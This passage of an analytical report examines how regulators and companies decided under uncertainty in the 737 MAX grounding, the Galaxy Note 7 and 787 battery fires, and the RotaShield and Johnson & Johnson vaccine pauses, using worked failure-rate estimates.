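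After the second crash, Congress ordered an outside review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) calls TARAM "an initial attempt" at the systematic risk assessment that airliners need. Its proposals for filling the gaps include human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in a given task, and a similar analysis for software. It also proposes stating the uncertainty in the inputs and accounting for it in decisions. These are what the MAX projection most needed, but the review did not judge that projection, because FAA managers declined to discuss it with the reviewers.

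With a range of values for f, the review board in Seattle would have seen that the answer could be 3% or 74%. The board discussed the analysis three times between late November and early February, and on February 13, 2019, the head of the FAA's Seattle office met Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX to sign a repair schedule based on the analysis. According to the FAA's written answers, TARAM is only one of the tools the board uses, but an analysis that sets a repair deadline also largely determines whether the product can stay in use until then.

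The day after the signing, the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two senior members of the House committee, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". Meanwhile, Boeing was proposing that training for the revised MCAS consist of written material. The FAA's training board doubted this would be enough but agreed on March 1 to evaluate the idea in simulators on March 13. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

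### March 10 to 13, 2019

Flight 302 crashed on Sunday, March 10. At the time, 59 airlines had 387 MAX aircraft in service, and US airlines operated 74 of them. The next day, the FAA told other countries' authorities that the MAX could keep flying. It acknowledged that outsiders were comparing the two crashes but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

Individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the accidents looked similar to them. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, later found this by reviewing the agency's emails and interviewing its officials, according to the Associated Press' *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official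 said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days if nobody changed the aircraft. The engineer never finished the document, and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data were missing.

For 387 aircraft, the 25% figure works out to one crash per 220 aircraft-years, compared with one per 9,600 in the FAA's December projection. If false activations were as frequent as that projection implied, about 43 in 100 crews would have to respond wrongly to produce the higher rate, rather than the 1 in 100 the FAA had assumed.

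An analyst who knew nothing about MCAS could have reached a similar figure. By March 10 the MAX had flown for roughly 280 aircraft-years and had crashed twice. At that rate, the chance of another crash within 60 days was about 36%. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could easily have been several times lower, but even that would have been hard to reconcile with the December projection.

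By Tuesday, March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "shows no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding. He also said no foreign authority had provided data that would justify one.

On Wednesday morning Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. Its staff put the flight paths of both aircraft on one screen, and the paths looked alike. Investigators at the crash site had also found a flap actuator, the device that moves a flap, in the retracted position. Bahrami told the committee's staff that this mattered because MCAS works only when the flaps are up. He walked to Elwell's office and said they had to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m., before anyone had read the flight recorders. The FAA's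 *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the site and "newly refined satellite data".

The new evidence was suggestive but thin. The actuator showed that the flaps were retracted, whereas extended flaps would have ruled out MCAS. But pilots normally retract the flaps soon after take-off, so retracted flaps would have been unsurprising in almost any crash at that stage of a flight. The matching flight paths were stronger evidence, although they showed only that the two aircraft had moved alike, not why. The evidence the FAA obtained on March 13 gave it reason to believe that an explanation it already had applied to a second crash.

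### How the FAA defended the wait

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, defended the agency's decisions at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2019. He cited other accidents after which the FAA had grounded no aircraft because it lacked data at the time, such as TWA flight 800, which exploded in 1996, and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. A regulator that grounded an aircraft type after every unexplained crash would ground many sound aircraft, because most crashes do not come from a fault that the whole fleet shares.

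This defence of the three days in March is stronger than it first appears. Suppose an airliner flies four times a day and has a fatal crash from ordinary causes once in five million flights. The MAX flew about 113 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the expected number of ordinary crashes in that time was about 0.033. If 1 crew in 100 failed, the expected number of MCAS crashes was 0.012. An official who trusted the December projection would therefore have thought an ordinary cause nearly three times as likely as MCAS to have brought down flight 302. But if 1 crew in 2 failed, MCAS was about 18 times as likely as all other causes combined. The December assumption kept the MAX in service over the winter and then made the second crash look unrelated to the first.

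The three-day wait also added relatively few expected deaths. At the engineer's rate, the chance that any of the 74 US aircraft would crash in those three days was about 0.3%. The same rate gives an expected 0.5 crashes across the whole fleet in the months between the two crashes, so the decision to keep flying over the winter was far more dangerous.

Dickson's defence of that earlier decision is weaker. When the committee's chair asked whether the December projection should have led to a grounding, he answered that "we really didn't know what the root cause" was. Indonesian investigators did need a year to finish their report, and the FAA could not yet say how the sensor had become faulty. But the FAA said in its written answers that it had settled on redesigning MCAS by the time it issued the directive. It had therefore found a contributing cause that it could plan to fix, whether or not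 this was the root cause. It lacked evidence that pilots could manage until the fix was ready.

The Inspector General was less critical of the FAA than the House committee was. HSToday reports that the 2023 review found the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its own process for assessing risk. But that process had weaknesses. The FAA had not updated its guidance on these assessments in over a decade, and AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* lists a lack of quantifiable data on human factors among the main problems. The Inspector General made seven recommendations, including that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, and the agency accepted them all.

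### Whether knowing the mechanism delayed the grounding

Because the FAA understood how MCAS failed, it could name a procedure to stop the failure as an alternative to grounding. Bahrami's interview supports the idea that this alternative kept the aircraft flying. He described the redesign as the fundamental remedy and the directive as an interim one. When the committee's staff said the FAA had decided the changes could wait, he replied, "Yes, we did." He justified this by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

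It is less clear what the FAA would have done if nobody had understood the Lion Air crash. Dickson's examples suggest that it would have left the MAX in service anyway, for lack of data. If so, knowing the mechanism did not delay the grounding. The best evidence that the FAA would have grounded the MAX is that it grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery failures that nobody could yet explain. In November 2018, however, the MAX had crashed only once.

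Knowing the cause of the first crash probably led the FAA to ground the plane sooner in March. Bahrami could see the significance of the flap actuator only because he knew when MCAS could activate, and comparing the two flight paths was useful because there was already an explanation for the first. Without that explanation, the FAA might well have waited for the flight recorders. Foreign authorities acted sooner than the FAA, and Elwell's complaint that they had given him no data suggests that they accepted less evidence.

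So the claim is plausible for the winter and probably wrong for March. It also gives the FAA slightly too much credit, because the agency understood only part of the mechanism. It knew how a false reading would move the stabilizer, but not how often two startled pilots, with the column shaking and several alerts showing, would work out what was happening in time. Understanding the technical part made the repair look simple, which may have drawn attention away from what the FAA had only assumed about pilots. An interim measure should be trusted only as far as there is evidence that people will carry it out, and the FAA could have tested this in November by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator.

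### What reinstatement required

The repair took far longer than the six weeks or so that Boeing had expected. The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, as Senator Charles Grassley later noted in a letter to the agency.

By December 2019 Boeing had made four main software changes, which a member of the FAA's technical advisory board described at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The flight control computers would compare the two angle-of-attack sensors and disable MCAS if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. A limit on stabilizer movement would ensure that pilots could still raise the nose with the column alone. MCAS would activate only once per episode of high angle of attack and would account for any trimming by the pilots. The two computers would also monitor each other and shut off the trim if one gave a command that the other did not.

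Each change blocks a specific step in the sequence that led to the crashes, so regulators could test the repair directly by feeding in a false reading and watching what happened. FAA test pilots found problems with the first version in 2019, and the extra monitoring between the two computers was part of the response.

The grounding also gave engineers time to find faults unrelated to the two crashes. In January 2020 the flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update. In April Boeing announced that it had to correct two more problems, one of which could cause a runaway stabilizer even when MCAS was not involved. A narrower order to switch off only MCAS might have returned the aircraft to service sooner with that fault still in it.

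The FAA also had to revisit its assumptions about pilots. Before approving any training, it planned to work with the European and Canadian authorities to measure how crews handled runaway stabilizers and trimmed by hand. Boeing had wanted written training material in January 2019 but was now proposing simulator sessions as well. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during recertification Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

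## Battery fires in the Galaxy Note 7 and the Boeing 787: acting on a wrong or missing diagnosis

The 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing had blocked each known step leading to a crash. When a lithium-ion battery burns, engineers can usually work out most of the steps in the failure but not what started it, because the fire destroys the evidence. In 2016 Samsung blamed fires in Galaxy Note 7 phones on their battery cells and sent out replacement phones with another supplier's cells, some of which also caught fire. In 2013 Boeing returned the 787 to service while its battery failures were still unexplained, and Boeing's fix worked better than Samsung's.

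### How a battery cell heats itself

Each cell in a 787 battery contains long strips of copper and aluminium foil, wound together with a thin plastic separator between them. The copper is coated with carbon and the aluminium with a lithium compound. As the cell charges and discharges, lithium ions travel between the coated strips, called electrodes, through a flammable liquid electrolyte. The separator lets the ions through but keeps the electrodes apart.

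An internal short circuit occurs when something conductive bridges a battery cell's electrodes. A large current then flows directly between them and heats the spot. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the investigation report on one of the 787 failures, lists the main causes as metal particles in the cell, a damaged separator, and deposits of copper or lithium that form inside.

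Once the cell is hot enough, its materials start to react and release heat, which speeds up the reactions. At about 130°C the separator melts, bringing more of the electrodes into contact. Engineers call this uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure thermal runaway. The pressure bursts a vent in the cell, releasing smoke and electrolyte that may catch fire. The heat can then start the same process in neighbouring cells.

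There may be very little warning before a battery fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the other 787 failure, and its report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) found that a 787 cell began to heat itself at 62°C, although Boeing allowed the battery to operate at up to 70°C. In one set of tests, thermal runaway came only about 0.8 seconds after the first small drop in a cell's voltage.

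An investigator who opens a burnt battery can therefore be certain of the failure mode and fairly sure of most of the mechanism. The root cause is much harder to find, because it may be a speck of metal or a crease in a foil at the point where the heat was greatest.

### The first Note 7 recall

Samsung launched the Note 7 on August 2, 2016, and within weeks owners reported phones overheating or catching fire. In early September Samsung began replacing phones, citing "a battery cell issue", according to International Business Times' *U.S. Announces Official Recall For Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones*. IBTimes UK's *Samsung recalls 1 million Galaxy Note 7 units in US* gives Samsung's initial count as 35 cases, and DW's *Samsung blames battery design for Galaxy Note 7 fiasco* (2017) puts the recall at 2.5 million phones. If the 35 cases were out of all 2.5 million phones, the failure rate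 was 14 per million.

The rate soon looked much worse. On September 15 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 1 million phones (CPSC, 2016). CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* lists 92 US reports of overheating, including 26 of burns and 55 of property damage. That is about 92 reports per million phones. Publicity may have prompted some of the reports, as it did with the X-cars, but a burnt phone is far better evidence than a driver's memory of a skid. Sound phones presumably catch fire very rarely, so few reports would be expected without a defect. Samsung and the CPSC did not need to know the cause to halt sales.

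Choosing a repair, however, did require knowing the cause. Owners could ask for a refund, a different phone, or a new Note 7 "with a different battery". On September 9, CPSC (2016) had urged owners to power down their phones and said it was still working out whether a replacement Note 7 was acceptable. Six days later, the replacement was part of the official remedy.

### Fires in the replacement phones

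In October the agency extended the recall to the replacement phones. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* lists 96 US reports of overheating, 23 of them new since September 15. That leaves 73 from the earlier period, for which the agency had previously counted 92. The number of burns had also fallen, from 26 to 13. Samsung or the agency had presumably rejected some of the earlier reports. The 23 new reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the replacement phones, since some may have come from people who had kept the original.

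Samsung had already discontinued the Note 7 by the time the agency extended the recall. According to AP, it did so two months after launching the phone. The company could not yet explain the new fires, but it no longer had a version it could presume safe, and its customers could easily buy something else. The decision looks right in hindsight, because Samsung did not announce an explanation until January, and a third version in October would have rested on another guess.

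### Two suppliers, two defects

By January 2017 about 700 Samsung researchers and engineers had tested more than 200,000 complete phones and more than 30,000 batteries. DJ Koh, the head of Samsung's mobile business, said in a statement in Comms Business that they had reproduced the failures. Three outside organisations, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, conducted their own investigations and joined Koh in presenting the results (Samsung, 2017). All of them concluded that the batteries had caused the failures.

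The scale of the tests makes sense because the failure was so rare. At 92 failures per million, about 18 of 200,000 phones would fail, while a laboratory testing a few hundred would probably see no failures unless it found a way to provoke the fault.

The original supplier's batteries had a design flaw in the upper right corner. According to *Samsung completes Galaxy Note7 investigation*, the electrodes there tended to bend, which in some cases let the positive and negative tabs touch and cause a short circuit. The replacement batteries did not have this flaw, but they had a manufacturing defect that also caused short circuits. The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017) identifies this defect as bad welding.

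Koh ruled out the phone's other hardware and its software. Testing loose batteries as well as complete phones can support that conclusion, because if a battery fails outside the phone, a fault in the phone isn't needed to explain the failure. But AP reported that analysts doubted whether Samsung had found the root cause. Their doubt was reasonable, because two unrelated defects in one model within two months would be an unlikely coincidence.

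Both kinds of fire may trace back to the battery specification, which Samsung had set and for which Koh took responsibility. If it left both suppliers too little margin for error, correcting it might have prevented both kinds of fire, and the bent electrodes and bad welds would be only the immediate causes.

The recall prompted by the first defect may also have helped to cause the second. According to the trade report that describes the bent electrodes, the welding defect arose while the supplier was rushing to meet demand. Much of that demand presumably came from Samsung's sudden need for batteries for as many as 2.5 million replacement phones.

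### Why the replacement batteries seemed safe

Samsung's September diagnosis was partly right, since the original batteries did have a dangerous defect. But Samsung mistakenly treated this defect as the whole explanation and presumed that batteries from another supplier were safe, although finding the defect was no evidence of that.

A clean record would have been some evidence, but it takes a lot of phones to establish one. If r is the failure rate and n the number of phones in use, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

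P(0) = e^(−nr).

If the replacement batteries had been as dangerous as the originals, with r at 92 per million, there would still have been a 40% chance of no failures among 10,000 phones used for as long as the original ones. Samsung would have needed about 33,000 phones to bring that chance below 5%, and about 330,000 to rule out a rate one-tenth as high with the same confidence.

Even that record would have covered only batteries made before the supplier sped up production. If the supplier introduced the welding defect while speeding up, the earlier batteries were a poor guide to the later ones.

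### Two 787 batteries in nine days

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The smoke came from the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. A firefighter suffered a minor burn. On January 16, the pilots of an All Nippon Airways 787 received a smoke warning in flight and made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The plane's main battery, the same model as the one that failed in Boston, had gone into thermal runaway. Four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides.

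Both airlines stopped flying the 787 on January 16. Later that day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded the six 787s in US service until their operator modified the battery system or took other action the agency approved. The FAA based the directive on the failure mode, citing the release of flammable electrolyte, heat damage and smoke. Japan and other countries also halted flights.

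The numbers alone were strong grounds for this. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet of 50 aircraft had flown 51,662 hours, so the expected number of failures was about 0.005. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures would have been about one in 75,000, so it was almost certainly wrong.

The estimate came from the record of similar cells in industrial use. GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, had about 14,000 of these cells in service, and none had failed. But the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing conditions in those installations with conditions in an aircraft.

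Boeing had also assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell, based mainly on a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. However, the battery case in the test lacked the ground wire used in the aircraft.

Japanese investigators think the ground wire mattered at Takamatsu. A cell very likely swelled, melted its insulation and touched a steel bar, which let a large current flow through the grounded case. The resulting electric arcs helped the heat spread. The investigators repeated the nail test on three batteries, and thermal runaway spread in the two with a ground wire but not in the one without. US investigators got it to spread without a ground wire by running the test at 70°C.

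During the 787's development, a battery caught fire in 2006 after overcharging, and a cell vented in 2009, probably because it had been repeatedly over-discharged and then fast-charged. Each time, the companies added protection against the cause they suspected. In its analysis, Boeing then treated overcharging as the only known way for a cell to vent with fire, but the NTSB ruled out overcharging as the cause of the Boston fire.

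### Back in service without a root cause

Investigators found several possible causes but could not establish what had started either short circuit. At GS Yuasa's factory, NTSB investigators saw workers flatten the wound foils in a way that could buckle them. Welding nearby gave off small metal particles, and the factory's scans were too coarse to show many such faults. In a laboratory test, the area around a riveted joint in one cell reached 157°C. The Japan Transport Safety Board suspected cold weather, which makes lithium deposits more likely.

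Boeing redesigned the battery anyway, and the FAA approved the changes in April 2013. Some changes, such as a narrower voltage range and better manufacturing checks, were meant to make a cell less likely to fail. Extra insulation was meant to keep a failure from spreading between cells. Boeing also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct leading outside the aircraft. If the battery overheats, pressure bursts a disc in the enclosure, and smoke and gas escape through the duct.

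The 787 returned to service on April 27 with an Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to AIN (2014). Japanese investigators published their report 17 months later and the NTSB adopted its own two months after that, but neither agency could explain how the short circuits had begun.

The enclosure let engineers judge the repair without that explanation. They can deliberately send a cell into thermal runaway and see whether anything harmful escapes, whatever might trigger the runaway in service. The NTSB later recommended this kind of test, under worst-case conditions, for new aircraft with lithium-ion batteries. It found Boeing's description of its tests on the redesigned battery consistent with that recommendation.

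On January 14, 2014, a redesigned battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. According to preliminary information, one cell had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the electrolyte. Boeing evidently had not removed every cause of cell failure, but the damage was much smaller this time.

It is harder to tell whether the redesign also made failures less frequent. Three failures occurred in fewer than 250,000 flight hours, two of them in the first 51,662. If the total was 250,000 hours and the failure rate never changed, the chance of at least two of the three occurring that early would be about 11%.

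### Removing a cause or containing its effects

Samsung's repair could work only if the original batteries were the whole problem. Boeing's enclosure can work against a metal particle, a buckled foil or a cause nobody has thought of, as long as the failure does its damage from inside the battery. Engineers could also test that condition directly, whereas Samsung could check its assumption about the new batteries only by examining them thoroughly or running a very large trial.

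Containment still depends on correctly identifying the worst effects of a failure. The 2006 nail test seemed to show that the old battery could contain a short circuit, but that conclusion was wrong because the test battery differed from the installed one. Boeing designed the new enclosure to withstand the failure of all eight cells, so the company did not have to rely on another prediction of how far the heat would spread.

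Samsung could hardly have put the Note 7's battery in a steel box with an exhaust duct, as Boeing did with the 787's, because the phone would have been impractical to carry. Containment is practical only when the harm has to pass through a place that engineers can guard, and many of the safeguards companies add to AI models rest on the assumption that it does.

The enclosure also does not keep the battery working. Japanese investigators found that a switch inside the Takamatsu battery had opened unexpectedly, very likely because a cell vented. They asked the FAA to consider whether the switch opening could contribute to a total loss of electrical power, and to make Boeing continue studying the short circuits, including the possible effects of uneven windings and low temperatures.

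## Two vaccine suspensions: bowel obstruction in 1999 and blood clots in 2021

Engineers could open the burnt 787 batteries and see which cells had failed, but a surgeon who treats an infant's blocked bowel a few days after a vaccination usually can't tell whether the vaccine caused it. When US health officials suspended the country's first rotavirus vaccine in July 1999, they had reports of 15 such infants, no more than chance would have produced, and they knew of no mechanism. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six patients developed an extremely rare clotting illness. Those six cases were stronger evidence than the 15 because the illness was so rare and researchers had just explained a similar one.

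### Fifteen reports and an expected count

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants and young children. In the late 1990s it hospitalised about 50,000 American children each year and killed at least 20. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 children a year. On August 31, 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's oral vaccine for infants aged 2, 4 and 6 months.

In trials before the vaccine was licensed, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one segment of the bowel folds into the next, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but Wyeth listed the condition on the package insert, and the federal Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommended monitoring for it.

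Reports of harm went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published on July 16, 1999, describes the 15 cases that had reached VAERS by July 7. Fourteen came from spontaneous reports and one from active monitoring. X-rays confirmed all 15. Eight infants needed surgery to unfold the bowel, and one needed 18 centimetres of bowel removed. All the infants recovered.

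To judge whether 15 was a lot, the CDC needed a background rate. New York hospital records from 1991 to 1997, before the vaccine, showed 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant observed for one year). Wyeth estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June 1. Each dose adds one infant-week of observation, so the expected count for the week after a dose is

1,500,000 × 7/365 ≈ 28,800 infant-years

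28,800 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases.

Allowing for uncertainty in the New York rate, the CDC estimated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases of bowel obstruction within a week of a dose. Of the 15 reported infants, 14 had received the vaccine before June 1, and 11 of those fell ill within a week of a dose, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

### Why 11 reports could still be too many

This comparison is uneven because the New York figure counts hospital cases, while the 11 are only the cases that somebody reported. The CDC knew that VAERS misses many cases but not how many. The table below, which is an illustration and not the CDC's own, shows how much the comparison depends on the share of cases that VAERS misses.

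| Share of cases reported | Reports expected by chance | Chance of 11 or more reports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14.7 | 87% |
| Half | 7.3 | 13% |
| A quarter | 3.7 | 0.15% |
| A tenth | 1.5 | less than one in a million |

There was some evidence in July that the share was low. None of the 15 reports came from Minnesota, yet state investigators who looked for hospital cases there found five vaccinated infants with intussusception.

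The background rate was uncertain too. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives a US range of 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infant-years, so the expected count would be between 5 and 16. At the low end, the chance of 11 or more cases would be about 2% even if doctors had reported every case. The CDC had used a figure near the top of the range.

The timing was harder to dismiss. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between the third and seventh day after a dose, and the other three on days 14, 29 and 59. If the vaccine played no part, the first and second weeks after a dose should have had roughly equal numbers of cases. Instead, the first week had 12 and the second had one, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 600 times. Doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which could produce a similar pattern. But this bias should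 also have led to reports of cases from the first two days, and there were none. A delay of a few days would fit a live vaccine virus that has to multiply in the bowel first.

CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 review, adds that VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Unreported cases matter less when RotaShield's reports are compared with reports for other vaccines, although RotaShield's label had specifically asked doctors to report the condition, which may have raised its count.

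The CDC also had early results from two studies that searched for cases instead of waiting for reports. At Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation, infants had received 16,627 doses. In the week after a dose, the rate of intussusception was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. Adjusted for age, the relative risk (the ratio of the two rates) was 5.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. The p-value was 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The interval is wide because the rate after vaccination was based on one case in 319 infant-years (16,627 weeks).

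In Minnesota, three infants developed bowel obstruction within a week of a vaccine dose, and two more did in the second week. The first-week rate was 292 per 100,000 infant-years, close to Kaiser's. At New York's background rate, about half a case would be expected in the first week.

The CDC acknowledged that neither study was large enough to establish a difference, and that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link. It was concerned because three sources agreed, but they may have been less independent than they seemed. The three vaccinated infants at Kaiser fell ill 3, 15 and 58 days after a dose, and three of the four Californian infants in VAERS fell ill after 3, 14 and 59 days. Some of these may have been the same children, though the Minnesota cases were new.

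### Why waiting until November cost little

On July 16 the CDC recommended postponing vaccination with RotaShield until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and the CDC expected more data within several months. An infant who missed a dose in August would lose little protection if vaccination resumed in time.

At the average pace since the launch, about 170,000 doses a month, doctors would have given nearly 600,000 more doses by November without the delay. Minnesota's rate implies about 5 extra cases of blocked bowel per 100,000 doses, so those doses would have caused roughly 27 more cases if the vaccine was responsible. An official who thought there was only a one-in-four chance of that would still have expected the delay to prevent about seven cases and do very little harm. With the same evidence in December,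 the choice would have been much harder, because postponement would then have left infants unprotected during the winter.

### From suspension to withdrawal

The news prompted many more reports, just as television film of a spinning car had prompted more reports about the X-cars. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of infants who fell ill before August 15. This time investigators could check the reports, and medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them.

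Two larger studies, both summarised in the CDC review, then measured the risk. A case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not, covered 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 controls in 19 states. Three to seven days after a first dose, infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception as unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110). A cohort study, which follows a group over time, covered 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated. The risk over the same days was 30 times as high in vaccinated children (interval 8.8 to 105). Both ratios are well above the nine- or tenfold risk that convinced Hill that smoking causes lung cancer.

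Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on October 15, 1999, and a week later ACIP withdrew its recommendation. In its notice of the withdrawal, the FDA (1999) still wrote only that the data suggested a "temporal association".

The five trial cases that led officials to look for a link between the vaccine and intussusception may have been a coincidence, though the link turned out to be real. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, all five followed a second or third dose, whereas the later studies found most of the risk after the first dose and none after the third.

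### How large the risk was

A 30-fold increase sounds enormous, but it applies to a rare condition for five days. At New York's background rate, it works out to

51/100,000 × 5/365 × 29 ≈ 1/4,900,

or one extra case for every 4,900 infants who received a first dose. At 18 cases per 100,000 infant-years, the lowest US figure, the same increase would mean one in 14,000. Published estimates vary almost as much. The CDC review gives one in 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives one in 4,670 to 9,474, and *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* gives one in 2,500 to 9,500.

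Researchers also considered whether the vaccine had caused extra cases or had only triggered the condition early in infants who would have developed it anyway. If it had only triggered cases early, vaccinated infants should have had a lower risk than unvaccinated infants in the following months. In the cohort study, the two groups had the same risk after the first 21 days, which counts against that explanation.

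The later estimates also suggest that VAERS had picked up few of the cases by July 1999. At one extra case per 10,000 doses, the CDC's round figure in 2004, the first 1.5 million doses would have caused about 150 cases on top of the 15 expected by chance. The 11 reports would be about 7% of that total, which is lower than the figure in the last row of the table. The CDC later estimated that VAERS had missed only about half of the cases, but this presumably counts reports that arrived after the publicity. In 1999 the CDC described the first-week reports as within the expected range, but in its 2004 review it called the 15 reported cases more than expected after allowing for likely under-reporting.

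### What is known of the mechanism

Nobody has fully explained how RotaShield caused the blockages. The 2004 review suggested swelling as an explanation. Rotavirus infection is associated with a thicker wall in the lower small intestine and enlarged lymph nodes, which might help one segment of bowel fold into the next (intussusception). The piece of bowel that surgeons removed from one of the first 15 infants did contain overgrown lymphoid tissue. If swelling were enough, however, rotavirus infection itself should cause intussusception, but *Incidence and risk factors for intussusception among children in northern Israel* reports that earlier studies had found no such link.

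Related vaccines have provided more evidence of causation, but not an explanation. Because of RotaShield, the makers of two successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Glass and Parashar report that neither trial showed a significant risk. Later monitoring in several countries did find a risk, which *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* puts at about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. It was again highest in the first week after a dose. Doctors continued to use both vaccines.

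### Whether the withdrawal was right

The risk of intussusception, about one in 10,000, was only part of the reason for the withdrawal. Rotavirus caused 50,000 hospital stays a year in a country with about 4 million annual births, so roughly one American child in 80 went to hospital with it, and the vaccine had prevented almost all such stays in trials. The CDC explains that intussusception is serious and that people in the US believed oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. Schwartz (2012), who interviewed six former CDC officials and advisers, found that concern for public confidence also strongly influenced the decision, because several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way.

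The argument about rehydration was much weaker in poor countries. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* cautioned that ACIP's decision might not apply where the disease was more common. Even so, *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) argued that the US withdrawal hampered efforts against a disease that was killing about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia.

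*Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases* cites an estimate that Rotarix would prevent 4,124 deaths among 9.5 million infants in 14 Latin American countries, and cause 172 hospital stays and 10 deaths from intussusception. At RotaShield's risk of one in 10,000, the same infants would have had about 950 cases of intussusception and 55 deaths from it. This assumes that RotaShield protected as well as Rotarix and that the same share of cases were fatal, but the benefit would be much larger than the harm even if these assumptions were only roughly right. The suspension in July 1999 looks right in hindsight. The permanent withdrawal is defensible for the United States but much harder to defend for the countries that lost the vaccine as a result.

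### Six blood clots in 2021

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of a clot in the large veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments in the blood that form clots. More than 6.8 million doses had been given, so the rate was about one case per 1.1 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

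The reported rate was over 100 times lower than the usual estimate for RotaShield. But doctors rarely see clots like these together with a shortage of platelets, because the shortage normally makes people bleed. If one person in a million developed the combination each year without the vaccine (an invented figure), the expected count for 6.8 million people over two weeks would be 0.26, and the chance of six or more cases would be about one in three million. Even at three times that background rate, the chance would be about one in 6,000. The six cases were therefore more like GM's broken wheels than the X-car skids.

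Doctors in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom had already described similar cases after adenovirus-based vaccines, as *Vaccine-Associated Autoimmunity* recounts. AstraZeneca's vaccine, like Johnson & Johnson's, uses a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry genetic instructions into cells. Within weeks, researchers had traced the AstraZeneca cases to an antibody.

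The antibody binds to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. Clusters of PF4 and antibody activate more platelets, which stick together and form clots. The clots use up platelets, so the platelet count falls. Doctors now call the condition vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT).

### What the mechanism changed

The antibody mattered immediately for the choice of treatment. Doctors usually give heparin for a clot, but heparin can provoke a similar reaction in which antibodies against PF4 cause clots. Schuchat and Marks warned that heparin "may be dangerous" for these patients. One purpose of the pause was to spread that warning. The FDA's acting head, Janet Woodcock, said the pause would give health care workers time to learn about the condition, The Hospitalist reported.

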